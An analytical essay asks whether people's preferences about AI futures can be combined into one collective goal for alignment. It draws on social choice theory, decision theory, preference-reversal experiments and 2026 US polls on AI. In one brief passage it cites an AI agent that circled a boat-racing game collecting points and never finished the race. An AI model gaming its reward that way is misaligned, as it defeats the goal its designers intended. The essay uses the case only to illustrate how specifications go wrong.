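# Whether people's preferences about the future can be combined into one collective goal

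## What one collective goal would require

As AI systems become more capable, someone has to decide what they should aim at. Some proposals are to find out what all of humanity wants from the future, combine the answers, and direct AI development towards the result. This idea draws on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them, and on social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual votes, rankings or judgements into collective ones.

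Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety research, called for mechanisms to "aggregate global opinion about what a good future should look like" in a January 2017 talk published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. The mechanisms would be open to inspection and hard to game, and people could benefit from them only as random members of humanity. At first, the output would serve as a reference point. An AI company could show that it was working towards a future that other people had also picked, and philanthropists and politicians could use the output to guide their decisions. Tallinn wanted the mechanism to eventually settle on something that could safely guide a superhuman AI.

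He acknowledged that what people say they value differs from what they actually value, that their values keep changing, and that attempts to combine values run into paradoxes. The aim has persisted despite these obstacles. In *The Gentle Singularity*, a blog post by OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2025) describes solving alignment as getting AI systems to act towards "what we collectively really want over the long-term". He adds that the world should soon start discussing how to define "collective alignment". Both men assume that there is, or could be, something that people collectively want. That assumption includes several smaller ones, each of which could be false even if the others are true.

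### Preferences, options and futures

Three deliberately simple futures illustrate the problem. In *Halt*, governments and companies hold AI at its present level. In *Tools*, developers build stronger AI, but people still direct it and still work. In *Handover*, AI runs most of the economy and nobody needs to work.

People can agree on important goals that don't help them choose between the three futures. Tallinn's favourite example of agreement is that everyone likes the planet at roughly room temperature. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) suggests another possible common objective, that humanity should persist. Almost everyone probably wants both, but humanity could persist on a comfortable planet in any of the three futures.

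People need preferences in order to choose. A preference here means one person's judgement that one thing is better than another, all things considered. Everyday speech uses the word more loosely, and Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, separates such judgements from enjoying one thing more than another, favouring a group, and simply picking the soup over the salad. In his example, Margaret Thatcher might object to public health care on ideological grounds and still favour strengthening the National Health Service on political ones. Each of these is a partial evaluation, and she has an overall preference only after weighing them. Similarly, a nurse comparing Tools with Handover may like the idea of free time, dread losing her profession and distrust whoever owns the machines, but none of these reactions is a preference between the two futures. Hausman points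 out that an overall comparison takes more thought than a comparison of enjoyment and leaves more room for mistakes.

It also matters whether people are comparing options or futures. An *option* is an act or policy open to someone in a particular setting, such as voting for a moratorium on large AI models or taking a job at an AI company. A *future* is a whole course of events, described in enough detail to compare it with another. People who want different futures can easily favour the same option, so their votes may not show which future they want. For example, one voter backs a moratorium because she wants Halt, while her neighbour backs it because he wants Tools and thinks developers need time to make strong AI controllable.

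The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, proposes that machines learn to predict which life each person would prefer, with a separate model for each of the billions of people on Earth. A preference among lives covers more than a preference among options but less than a preference among futures, because a person's own life could go much the same way in two worlds that differ enormously for everybody else.

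In a *complete ranking*, every item is above, below or tied with every other. Theorists usually also require the ranking to be transitive, so someone who ranks Tools above Halt and Halt above Handover must rank Tools above Handover. Completeness can be hard to satisfy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) mentions a person who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids of Giza would be better or worse than the extinction of the giant panda. If neither is better and they are not equally good, the two are *incomparable*, and a ranking that includes both cannot be complete.

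### Stated, revealed and ideal preferences

Someone running Tallinn's mechanism would then have to decide which preferences to collect. Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) reviews what an AI system could follow, from literal instructions to moral values. His discussion suggests three kinds of evidence about what people want, and these can conflict.

*Stated preferences* are what people say they want, in a survey, on a ballot or in an instruction. They are easy to gather and respect people's own words, but those words leave a lot out. Gabriel recalls King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got exactly that. He also cites an AI agent trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game, which circled collecting points and never finished the race. Similarly, someone might sincerely tell a pollster that "nobody should have to work" and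 still hate Handover, which fits that description.

*Revealed preferences* are those that an observer infers from behaviour. Economists have studied them for decades, and people don't have to put their wants into words for an observer to infer them. But the same behaviour fits many different sets of goals, so the observer has to add contested assumptions about how rational people are. People also choose things that harm them, through ignorance, addiction or too much focus on the present, and those with few opportunities may learn to want little.

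Another of Gabriel's objections matters more here. Behaviour is informative only about choices people actually face, and nobody has been offered a choice between Halt, Tools and Handover. A translator who uses AI every day because her competitors do has revealed a preference among the options in her trade, so it would be a mistake to count her as a vote for Handover.

*Ideal preferences* are what people would want if they were informed and rational. Altman's "really" seems to refer to these, since he complains that social media feeds serve short-term preferences by overriding long-term ones. Idealising removes some obvious errors, but someone has to choose which corrections to make, and the result is no longer simply a record of what people want. It may not be decent either, since, as Gabriel notes, following David Hume, a fully informed and logical person can still want to harm others. Extrapolated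 preferences, which are what people would want after learning more and thinking longer, take this approach furthest, though *Positive Alignment* (2026) does not assume that human flourishing has a single coherent endpoint.

*Position* (2026) argues that developers should not align AI to aggregated human preferences, because even coherent preferences often push societies towards dysfunction. On this view, evolution shaped our preferences for short-term survival and tribal cohesion, and large technological societies need something else. The paper instead proposes minimum standards such as accuracy and honesty, which it justifies by what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want to encounter. That justification itself appeals to ideal preferences, so somebody would still have to find out what people aspire to and whether they all aspire to the same thing. They may well agree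 on honesty, but it is much harder to believe that they would agree on the choice between Halt and Handover.

### Why a goal asks for more than a decision

Even if everyone's preferences were known, combining them would require an *aggregation rule*, a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one collective ranking or choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* treats the rule as a function that assigns an output to every possible combination of individual inputs. The number of combinations grows quickly. With ties allowed, one person can rank three futures in 13 ways, so three people can produce 13 × 13 × 13, or 2,197, combinations, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) calculates for any three alternatives. Anyone who proposes a rule has to accept its output for every combination, including those where people disagree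 in awkward ways.

Some rules for combining preferences return one winning alternative, and others return a whole ranking. The standard terms, given in lecture slides by the computer scientist Nisarg Shah, are "social choice function" for the first kind and "social welfare function" for the second. A social choice function is enough to make a decision, but a *collective goal* requires a social welfare function, because it is a single consistent ranking of futures that a group, or an AI acting for it, could pursue.

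A group can make a good decision by vote and still have no collective goal, because the vote may identify only the winner. Suppose nine people each name their favourite future. Four choose Tools, three choose Halt and two choose Handover, so Tools wins under the usual rule. Some years later, it turns out that nobody can keep strong AI under human direction, which rules out Tools. The group can't tell from the ballots whether to aim for Halt or Handover, because nobody recorded a second choice. Halt would win seven to two if the four Tools supporters all preferred it to Handover, but Handover would win six to three if they all preferred it to Halt.

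Collecting full rankings of the three futures would solve the problem only for this case, because each future can take many forms. In some versions of Tools, half of all jobs disappear, and in some versions of Handover, people keep the power to switch the machines off. Ten yes-or-no features are enough to describe 1,024 different futures, which form 523,776 pairs. A complete goal has to rank every pair, but no electorate will ever vote on more than a tiny fraction of them.

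Individuals mostly get by without a full ranking of outcomes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, a person choosing among five objects who knows which one she likes best has no need to rank the other four. An AI may need a fuller ranking, depending on what it is supposed to do with it. Gabriel contrasts two visions of advanced AI. In one, a human principal continuously directs the system, so a steady supply of decisions might be enough. In the other, the system works too fast for continuous direction and must cope with situations that nobody foresaw. It then needs some basis for choosing where it has no instruction, and a ranking of outcomes would supply one. The need for a collective goal is therefore strongest in something like Handover and much weaker in Tools. Tallinn's proposal covers both ends of this range, since the result could be a rough reference point for developers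 or an objective for a superhuman AI, and the first requires much less of the public's preferences than the second.

In 1954 the economist James Buchanan criticised Kenneth Arrow, the founder of modern social choice theory, for demanding that collective choices be as consistent as an individual's are expected to be. Arrow later answered that a consistent ranking keeps the outcome from depending on the path a group takes to reach it. It seems to me that Buchanan was right that this standard is too strict for a single vote.

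Arrow's answer is stronger for a long series of choices. Societies will probably face the choice between Halt and Tools well before anyone can build Handover, and engineering progress determines that order. If the final outcome depended on that order, it would depend as much on the timing of inventions as on what people wanted.

### The chain of requirements

For Tallinn's mechanism to produce a goal that an AI could pursue on humanity's behalf, at least four things have to be true:

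1. People have preferences about whole futures, and not only about the options in front of them.
2. Those preferences are stable enough to record, so that the same person gives much the same answer next month or to a differently worded question.
3. Some aggregation rule combines them into one consistent ranking.
4. The ranking still holds as time passes, while circumstances change and people change with them.

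The remedy depends on which step fails. If people have no real view on Tools versus Handover, a larger survey just collects more guesses. It would be better to help them form a view, or to ask about narrower options that they understand, though the answers would then settle particular decisions without producing a collective goal. If people have views but give inconsistent answers, the measurement may be at fault. Gabriel notes that people's preferences are often inconsistent and vary with how the choice is described. Pollsters can vary the wording, ask again later, and give little weight to answers that change.

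Arrow proved that no rule for combining people's rankings can meet all of a short list of reasonable-looking conditions, even with perfect knowledge of those rankings, so better polling would not solve the problem. The remaining options are to relax a condition, use richer information than rankings, or accept an incomplete result. Korinek and Balwit (2022) choose the third option in *Aligned with Whom?*. Their benchmark of "ideal social alignment" assumes that society has a complete set of preferences over every choice relevant to the AI system, and they regard it as unattainable in practice. They think a society can have only a partial ordering. For example, people might agree that Tools beats both Halt and Handover but never agree on how to rank those two. An AI system could respect the agreed part but would have no collective instruction about the rest. Korinek and Balwit expect agreement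 to shrink as groups grow, which is a problem for a goal meant to cover all of humanity.

*Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* goes further, arguing from the world's persistent failures to coordinate that human preferences do not combine into any stable or consistent collective interest. This evidence doesn't quite support the conclusion, because countries can all prefer the same outcome and still fail to bring it about when each waits for the others to act. Tallinn also separates agreement from coordination when he laments humanity's poor record of coordinating on things it already knows to be valuable. Such a failure calls for treaties and enforcement, and a new rule for combining preferences would not fix it.

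A goal that passed every earlier test can still fail later if people's preferences change. Korinek and Balwit imagine a perfect altruist who runs an AI system according to society's preferences. If those preferences change and the altruist keeps following the old ones, the altruist has become a dictator, even with the same motives as before. The obvious remedy is to keep the goal open to revision, through repeated votes or instructions that expire. How well that works depends on the future people have picked. Under Tools, people who change their minds can give new directions, but under Handover they would have to change the course of systems that already run most of the economy.

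## Whether people can rank whole futures

A rule can combine people's rankings of futures only if people have such rankings, and much work in economics and AI assumes that they do. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual model, in which each person has a "complete, context-independent ordering over all possible outcomes". Philosophers call an outcome specified in every detail a possible world. On the strongest version of the view, a rational person ranks all possible worlds, and Halt, Tools and Handover each cover a huge number of the worlds she ranks.

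Defenders of the view claim only that a rational person chooses as if she had such a list, because otherwise her choices can leave her worse off. The argument for transitivity is that someone who prefers Tools to Halt, Halt to Handover and Handover to Tools would pay a little for each swap and end up where she began, with less money. The usual argument for completeness is weaker. It holds that a person who has to choose between two things will pick one, so the pick can count as her preference.

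*Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* illustrates the model with food. An agent ranks several foods, learns that there is no bread, and chooses the highest-ranked food left. She has the ranking before she learns what is available, and learning this only removes options from it. On the opposing view, people form preferences over the options in a particular setting, rather than drawing on a complete ranking they already have.

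### Small worlds and the grand world

The statistician Leonard Savage laid one of the main foundations of the standard model and was frank about its limits. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972), he splits a decision into acts, states of the world and consequences. In his example, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. Each act has one consequence if the egg is good and another if it is rotten.

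Savage's first postulate is that a person can rank all the available acts, with ties allowed. He proves that a person who satisfies this and six more postulates chooses as if she gave each consequence a utility, multiplied it by the probability of the state that produces it, and took the act with the highest total.

A thorough cook would also plan what to do if the omelet is ruined, and what to do after that. Taken to the limit, this leads to the *grand world*, in which a person makes only one decision, how to live, and plans for every contingency in advance. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous", since people cannot even plan a picnic or play chess that way. They instead make decisions in *small worlds*, which ignore most of the distinctions between states. Savage could not give a general rule for choosing a good small world and thought it might be a matter of judgement and experience.

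Even in a small world, what is treated as a consequence is really another act with uncertain results. Savage imagines Jones, who can have a sedan, a convertible or a thousand dollars. Jones is sure to get whichever he picks, but its value to him depends on what happens later. The convertible is worth much more if he gets a long holiday somewhere warm, and he will want the cash if his family falls ill.

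Savage also found that a small world can satisfy all his postulates and still give the wrong probabilities. Suppose a woman thinks Tools and Handover equally likely, and that a cash prize would be worth three times as much to her under Tools, where people still live on their wages. An observer who infers her beliefs from her bets will calculate:

apparent probability of Tools = (0.5 × 3) ÷ (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.75

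Her bets are consistent, yet the observer is badly wrong about what she expects. Savage thought people were unlikely to be fooled like this, though his failure to find a practical test for it was "ground for caution". His reassuring example was a lottery, where the number on the winning ticket doesn't affect what a car is worth to the winner. That example doesn't apply to whole futures, because a change as large as Handover alters the value of nearly everything else.

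Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, takes Savage to have restricted his theory to small worlds, where a person can check her judgements against each other in advance and revise them until they are consistent. Savage's own words are a little milder, since he called it ridiculous to plan a whole life at once but kept the grand decision as an idealisation to guide his argument. On either reading, Savage gives no reason to think that real people have a ranking of whole futures. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, adds that people construct their small worlds as well as their preferences. On his account, an expected-utility analysis is an argument by analogy with a gambler in a pure game of chance. The analogy seems weak for Tools and Handover, since a gambler knows the prizes and the odds.

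### Ranking propositions instead of worlds

In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey offered a version of the theory that doesn't require anyone to describe a whole world. People instead rank propositions, such as "AI does most work". A proposition's desirability is the average desirability of the ways it could come true, weighted by how likely each is if the proposition is true.

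Suppose a pensioner considers three futures in which AI does most work. She gives 90 points to one where everyone shares the income and people stay in control, 30 to one where everyone shares the income but people lose control, and 0 to one where they lose both. She puts the chances of these at 30%, 40% and 30%, so "AI does most work" scores 27 + 12 + 0 = 39. She gives "people do most work" 50 points, so she prefers that people do most work. Her son gives every future the same points but puts the chances at 70%, 20% and 10%. His total for "AI does most work" is 63 + 6 + 0 = 69, so he prefers that AI do most work.

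Jeffrey's approach fits the way people talk about the future. However, a ranking of propositions mixes what people value with what they expect, and the pensioner and her son disagree only about what to expect. The theory still assumes completeness, which means a person has to rank every proposition in the set, including odd ones such as "AI does most work or the pandas die out".

### Preferences that depend on the question

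Psychologists have tested whether people have stable rankings of bets with two outcomes, which are far simpler than whole futures. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971), 173 male students chose between imaginary bets in pairs. In one pair, the first bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the second had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both bets pay just under $4 on average. After about an hour of other work, the students saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each.

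If students used the same ranking to choose between bets and to price them, they would put a higher price on the bet they had chosen. But 127 of the students (73%) put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safer bet. Carelessness would produce mistakes in both directions, yet 83% of the students never put a higher price on the safer bet after choosing the long shot.

Lichtenstein and Slovic then gave 14 students careful individual instructions and let them play for real money. Six reversed at every opportunity and another five sometimes did. The researchers interviewed these 11 and pressed them to fix the inconsistency. Six changed their answers after a little persuasion, and three only after hearing how an opponent could use their answers as a "money pump". The remaining two insisted that their answers reflected how they felt.

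One student's answers in an interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic show how the pump works. He valued a long shot at 550 points and a safer bet at 400, yet chose the safer bet all three times. An opponent could sell him the long shot for 550, swap it for the safer bet, and buy that back for 400. The student would then own neither bet and have lost 150 points, and the opponent could repeat the trades.

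The effect also appeared among gamblers playing with their own money at the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, analysed 53 games by 44 players, including seven dealers. When players chose the safer of two favourable bets, they priced the riskier one higher 81% of the time.

The psychologists think that people pricing a bet start from the amount they could win and don't adjust far enough for the odds. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* reports a later study that supports this account, in which only 10% of the reversals came from circular preferences. The other 90% came from differences between how people priced bets and how they chose between them, mostly from overpricing the long shot.

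The same problem affects questions of public policy. In one experiment that Slovic describes, people compared two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When asked to choose between them, 67% chose the one that saved more lives. Other people saw the same figures with one missing and filled it in to make the programmes equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. In another experiment, 41% of people chose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher cash value on the computer.

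Slovic concludes that people facing complex or unfamiliar choices construct their preferences on the spot rather than reading them off a "master list". They may do this by relying on whichever attribute seems most important, or by ignoring what the options share. A *constructed preference* is one formed while answering a question, so it depends partly on how the question is asked. It also may not last. Simon et al. (2008) found that preferences that shifted during a decision had returned to their starting point a week later, and in a second experiment within 15 minutes.

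These results don't make preferences arbitrary, since nobody in the studies would have chosen less money over more. The problems arise when people have to trade one good thing against another, and a choice between Tools and Handover consists almost entirely of such trade-offs.

### When the menu matters

In the 1990s, the economist Amartya Sen gave examples of people whose choices depend on the menu for good reasons. A polite dinner guest leaves the last apple in the basket but takes one if there are two. Another person accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but he would decline if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine, because he would learn something about his host from the extra option. In these cases, adding an item that the person doesn't choose changes how they rank the others, whereas in the food example the menu only limited which items were available.

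A defender of complete rankings can include the setting in the description of each option. "Taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" are then different options, and the guest can rank both consistently. Similarly, many people would see a difference between a Handover that they voted for and an identical Handover that was the only future on offer. A whole future includes the history of how people came to it, so a ranking of whole futures can allow for menu effects. But "Handover" then no longer names a single option, even if someone specifies everything that happens after it begins.

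### Incomparable futures

People may also be unable to rank two futures even when the options are fixed and the question is carefully worded. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes someone who must either stay in a democracy, where she is at severe risk of poverty, or move to a country where she would have material security but no political freedom. She may think that neither option is better, but also that they aren't equally good.

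She is not necessarily indifferent. Savage suggested checking this by adding a bonus to either of the two acts. If a person is truly indifferent between them, even an arbitrarily small bonus should make her prefer the act that carries it. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz treated failure of this kind of test as the mark of incomparability, which he called incommensurability. The *small-improvement argument* turns the test into a proof. For the nurse who likes the free time in Handover and dreads losing her profession, the improved option could be Tools+, which is Tools with one extra day of paid holiday a year.

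1. She judges neither Tools nor Handover to be better.
2. She judges Tools+ to be better than Tools.
3. She does not judge Tools+ to be better than Handover, because one day's holiday doesn't settle a question about her profession.
4. If Tools and Handover were tied, anything better than Tools would also be better than Handover, so Tools+ would be better than Handover.
5. Step 4 contradicts step 3, so Tools and Handover are not tied.

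Since neither is better and they are not tied, they are incomparable, and her ranking has a gap.

Critics usually attack the third step by arguing that one of the two futures may be better and the nurse just doesn't know which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recognises this kind of incompleteness, which comes from a lack of knowledge or reflection and has a single correct resolution. If she were comparing two cups of coffee, she could taste both and rule out ignorance. She can't try both futures, so the argument shows that her ranking is incomplete but not whether more information would complete it. However, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite two experimental studies as evidence that some people's preferences really are incomplete.

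The philosopher Ruth Chang accepts the argument but denies that such items are beyond comparison. She asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative, and imagines a terrible painter who is clearly less creative than Mozart. She then imagines improving the painter in tiny steps until he equals Michelangelo. She argues that no tiny step could turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable. Since neither is better and they are not equal, she concludes that they stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par". Others reply that "more creative" is vague and that comparability with Mozart is lost gradually over the steps. Chang's view also rules out a complete ranking, because such a ranking can only place one item above, below or level with another.

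### Choosing with an incomplete ranking

A person with gaps in her ranking can still make many choices. If she has one clear favourite, she can choose it, as in the encyclopedia's example of the five objects. If she doesn't, she can still reject any option that is worse than another available one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that AI systems could represent such preferences with several scores instead of one. Suppose the nurse gives each future two scores, based on what she cares about most, and prefers one future to another only if it scores higher on both.

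| Future | If her profession matters most | If free time matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Tools+ | 71 | 41 |
| Tools | 70 | 40 |
| Handover | 20 | 90 |
| Halt | 15 | 10 |

She prefers every other future to Halt, and Tools+ to Tools, but she can't rank either version of Tools against Handover. If she had to vote, she could rule out Halt and Tools, but she couldn't use her preferences to choose between Tools+ and Handover.

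Every real AI policy is a gamble, which makes ranking harder. A policy with an even chance of Handover or Halt scores 17.5 and 50, so she can't rank it against Tools either. Over a series of decisions, she might also accept a move from Tools+ to Handover, since neither is better, and later accept a move from Handover to Tools for the same reason. She would then have something she considers strictly worse than Tools+. She can avoid this by refusing anything worse than an option she has already given up, but then her decisions depend on her past choices as well as on the futures available.

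### Why futures are harder than bets

The students in the betting experiments knew every prize and every probability, and their rankings still depended on which question they were asked. Futures are harder to rank, most obviously because any description leaves out most of what matters. Pollsters usually describe an AI future in a sentence or two. Someone who reads that "nobody needs to work" has to guess who owns the machines, whether her children will find anything worth doing, and whether anyone can reverse the change. Two people who say they prefer Handover may have filled in these gaps so differently that they prefer different futures. Longer descriptions help, but they also give the writer more chances to influence the answer.

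*Are Rational Actor Models Rational Outside Small Worlds* contrasts finding the soup can that uses the least tin with designing an aircraft's flight control system. The first problem has a best answer that can be proved with geometry. In the second, uncertainty about operating conditions can undermine the idea that a best answer exists. This difficulty is greater when people choose between futures, because they don't know all the conditions that could arise.

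People usually fill the gaps in a description from experience. A person who has owned a sedan and a convertible knows what each is like, but nobody has lived in Tools or Handover. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences teach people things they could not have learned any other way, and that some also change what they care about most. Having a first child can do both. Beforehand, a person can't know what being a parent will be like for her, and afterwards she may judge the choice by values she acquired by becoming a parent.

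Handover could have the same effect on a whole population. The nurse dreads losing her profession, but after twenty years without work she might find her old attachment to it puzzling. If she then says that Handover is better, it isn't obvious which of her two judgements should overrule the other. This problem arises before anything has changed, because she can foresee that Handover would change how she judges it. How much weight to give to changed minds is a separate problem.

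Paul's critics reply that prospective parents can ask other parents. That helps less here, because the first people to enter Handover will have nobody to ask. A better reply is that people care about more than what a future would feel like. Someone can rank a future low because it is unjust or because most people die in it, without knowing what living there is like. Paul's argument therefore casts more doubt on judgements about daily life in Handover than on judgements about its worst outcomes.

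### What practice and simpler questions can settle

Economists resisted the evidence on preference reversals for years. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), David Grether and Charles Plott ran experiments designed to discredit it. They addressed 13 objections, including the worry that students behave oddly around psychologists, and the reversals persisted. Plott later proposed the discovered preference hypothesis in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). Under this hypothesis, people answer impulsively when a task is unfamiliar, but with practice, feedback and good incentives they discover what they want and choose consistently.

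Constructed preferences needn't stay unstable, at least for things that people buy or bet on repeatedly. Slovic reports that two teams of economists finally eliminated preference reversals in market settings by using repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. But these results don't show that practice uncovers a preference that already existed. A student who keeps losing points to a money pump will learn to make his prices match his choices, and he can do this by changing either one.

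Plott also gives a practical defense of the standard theory in *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets*. He accepts that direct tests can reject it, but says that economists keep it because no alternative accomplishes as much. That is a good reason to use the theory to model markets, but it is little evidence about whether people can rank whole futures. A society can't live through Handover several times and compare the results, the way a town can try a four-day week and go back to five.

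A more promising reply is that people can judge features of futures even if they can't judge whole ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that an enormous list of comparisons between complete histories of the universe would give little guidance in a new situation. They suggest modelling how people form preferences from values such as honesty or health, though they ultimately want AI systems to follow norms suited to their roles rather than anyone's preferences. Edelman and colleagues argue that there are infinitely many possible comparisons, so choosing which few to ask about already requires a theory of what people value.

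Ranking futures would be a far smaller task if people could value each feature of a future separately. Ten yes-or-no features describe 1,024 possible futures, but if each feature adds or subtracts a fixed amount of value, ten numbers are enough to rank them all. But features interact, so the value of one can depend on another. "Nobody has to work" is attractive if everyone has an income and frightening if they don't. Allowing for interactions between pairs adds another 45 numbers, and some interactions involve three or more features.

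Those numbers are also trade-offs, and people's answers about trade-offs were unreliable in the road safety study. People can be much more confident when two futures differ in only one respect and it is clear which is better. The nurse can say at once that Handover with a working off switch is better than Handover without one. But if someone asks how many hours of work a week she would accept for the switch, her answer may well depend on whether she has to name a number or choose between two packages.

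## What people say about AI futures when asked

People can judge a single feature of a future more confidently than a whole future, and pollsters mostly ask about single features, such as whether a world without work would be good or whether AI should be in charge. They also ask about possible actions, such as slowing AI development. Americans answered many such questions in 2026.

### Futures that AI companies describe as success

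In November 2026, the polling firm Blue Rose Research surveyed just over 2,000 people, selected to represent American adults, about the futures that AI companies present as the reward for getting AI right. None of these futures involves a catastrophe. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports the main results, several of which concern superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The descriptions below are Teslo's summaries, not the original questions.

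| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Oppose legal rights for AI | 72% |
| Want humans to make all major decisions | 68% |
| View an AI-run future negatively | 67% |
| Oppose a world without work | 65% |
| Reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% |
| Would push a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |
| Want no superintelligent AI agents to exist | 45% |

Only 20% welcomed a world without work, and 15% were unsure. A random sample of this size has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so chance can't explain a gap of 45 points. Most of the answers count against Handover.

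Teslo reads the poll as a rejection of AI "gone right". That reading depends on what people pictured, since "a world without work" could mean leisure on a good income or mass unemployment. Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* describes an earlier Blue Rose survey that asked 12,000 Americans to imagine that robots and AI do almost all paid work. The most popular answer on ownership was that every citizen should own an equal share of the machines. Yet few people liked the idea of being free to pursue their own interests. It was more popular among younger people and non-voters, but the share who liked it was below 30% in both groups.

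Ramamurti concludes that most people want the dignity and purpose of a paid job even if they don't need the wage. This supports Teslo's reading because it suggests lost income is only part of the objection. The slides in Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) also support this reading. When asked how the government should protect people from losing jobs to AI, 54% chose creating good jobs and 17% chose giving people money directly.

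The answers about AI being in charge are harder to interpret, because they may reflect what people think of today's AI. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 28.9% of Americans agreed that generative AI can operate in the public's best interest, and 20.2% agreed that it can tell right from wrong. Someone with those doubts could reject a world run by AI but accept it if they trusted the AI. Pollsters could test this by asking people to suppose that the AI is honest and competent, though some respondents would surely reject that premise.

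### Stopping AI or slowing it

Two months before the Blue Rose poll, CBS News reported in *Will AI harm humans?* that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. In the later poll, 58% said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing, but the question gave them no way to choose a slower pace, which may explain why the two results seem to conflict.

Some invented numbers show how both results could be true. Suppose 25% of people most want to stop AI, 55% most want to slow it down, and 20% most want to carry on as now. If three-fifths of those who favour slowing down would rather stop than carry on, then 58% of people (25% + 33%) would push the button, even though a majority most want to slow down.

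In a US survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), nearly three-quarters of respondents backed slow, regulated development of AI, and just under two-thirds backed an immediate pause until AI is proven safe. Because these shares total well over 100%, at least a third of respondents must have backed both.

Whether people would push the button depends on what they expect to happen otherwise, as well as on which futures they prefer. Suppose a voter gives Tools 80 points, Halt 50 and Handover 0, and thinks further progress will lead to either Tools or Handover. She will push the button if she puts the chance of Tools below 62.5%, because the expected score of further progress is then below 0.625 × 80 = 50, the score she gives Halt. Her answer looks like a vote for Halt even though Tools is her favourite future.

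The Blue Rose results are slight evidence of this. Assuming everyone answered both questions, at least 13% of the sample would press the button to stop AI from advancing but didn't say that superintelligent agents should never exist. Some of them may have thought of the button as a pause.

Answers about the pace of development are more consistent across polls. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which 64% of adults said that AI was developing too fast, 27% that the pace was about right and 8% that it was too slow. An earlier Blue Rose poll found 57%, 26% and 2%, with 15% unsure. However, people who answered "too fast" could want any slower pace, including a complete stop.

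Some pollsters make people choose between aims. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters favoured careful development to manage risks, and two in ten favoured rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. The Associated Press poll had people rate each aim separately, and slightly under half called competing with China extremely or very important. The samples differ, but many people seem to care about competing with China and still put caution first, a trade-off that separate ratings would not have shown.

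### What wording changes and what it leaves alone

In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compares five US surveys that asked about AI in different ways. In all five, more people were negative than positive. The size of the gap depended heavily on which answers people could choose from.

In a Pew Research Center survey, 52% of people said they were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% said they were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose a middle option, equally concerned and excited. When Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, 55% said harm and 34% said good. The negative share is about the same in both surveys, but the positive share is almost four times as large in Quinnipiac's.

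Blue Rose's slides from March 2026 show much the same pattern. The firm asked one question about the "long-term impact of Artificial Intelligence on society as a whole" and another about its "future development".

| Question | Optimistic | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term impact on society | 18% | 39% |
| Future development | 44% | 41% |

Again, the share of pessimists barely changed. This suggests that people with a negative view hold it fairly firmly, while many others call themselves optimists or not depending on how the question is asked. The reported balance of opinion therefore depends mostly on how pollsters treat people without a strong view.

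The think tank ITIF attacked the same slides in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026). It accused Blue Rose of burying the even split of 44% to 41% and leading with the 69% who thought AI smarter than humans would be mostly harmful. ITIF itself left out the less favourable result of 18% to 39%. Companies are trying to build smarter-than-human AI, so asking about it is reasonable, though ITIF dismisses it as science fiction.

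ITIF has a better objection to a question about government priorities. Blue Rose offered a choice between helping workers who lose their jobs, at some cost to company profits, and helping companies innovate "even if it allows tech companies to profit while eliminating jobs". The first got 58% and the second 20%. As ITIF points out, the question assumes that workers and companies can gain only at each other's expense. Someone who thinks both could gain has no suitable answer, so the 58% shows little about what she wants. The slides also end with results on which messages raise support for Democrats, so Blue Rose had a reason to look for wording that would do so.

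Adding one word to a survey question can change what people are judging. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) found that 38% of US adults supported legal rights for sentient AI in 2023. In the November 2026 Blue Rose poll, 72% opposed legal rights for AI, which leaves at most 28% in favour. Opinion may have hardened between the two surveys, but people judging "sentient" AI also have to assume that it can feel, and doubt about that is probably a main reason to refuse AI rights.

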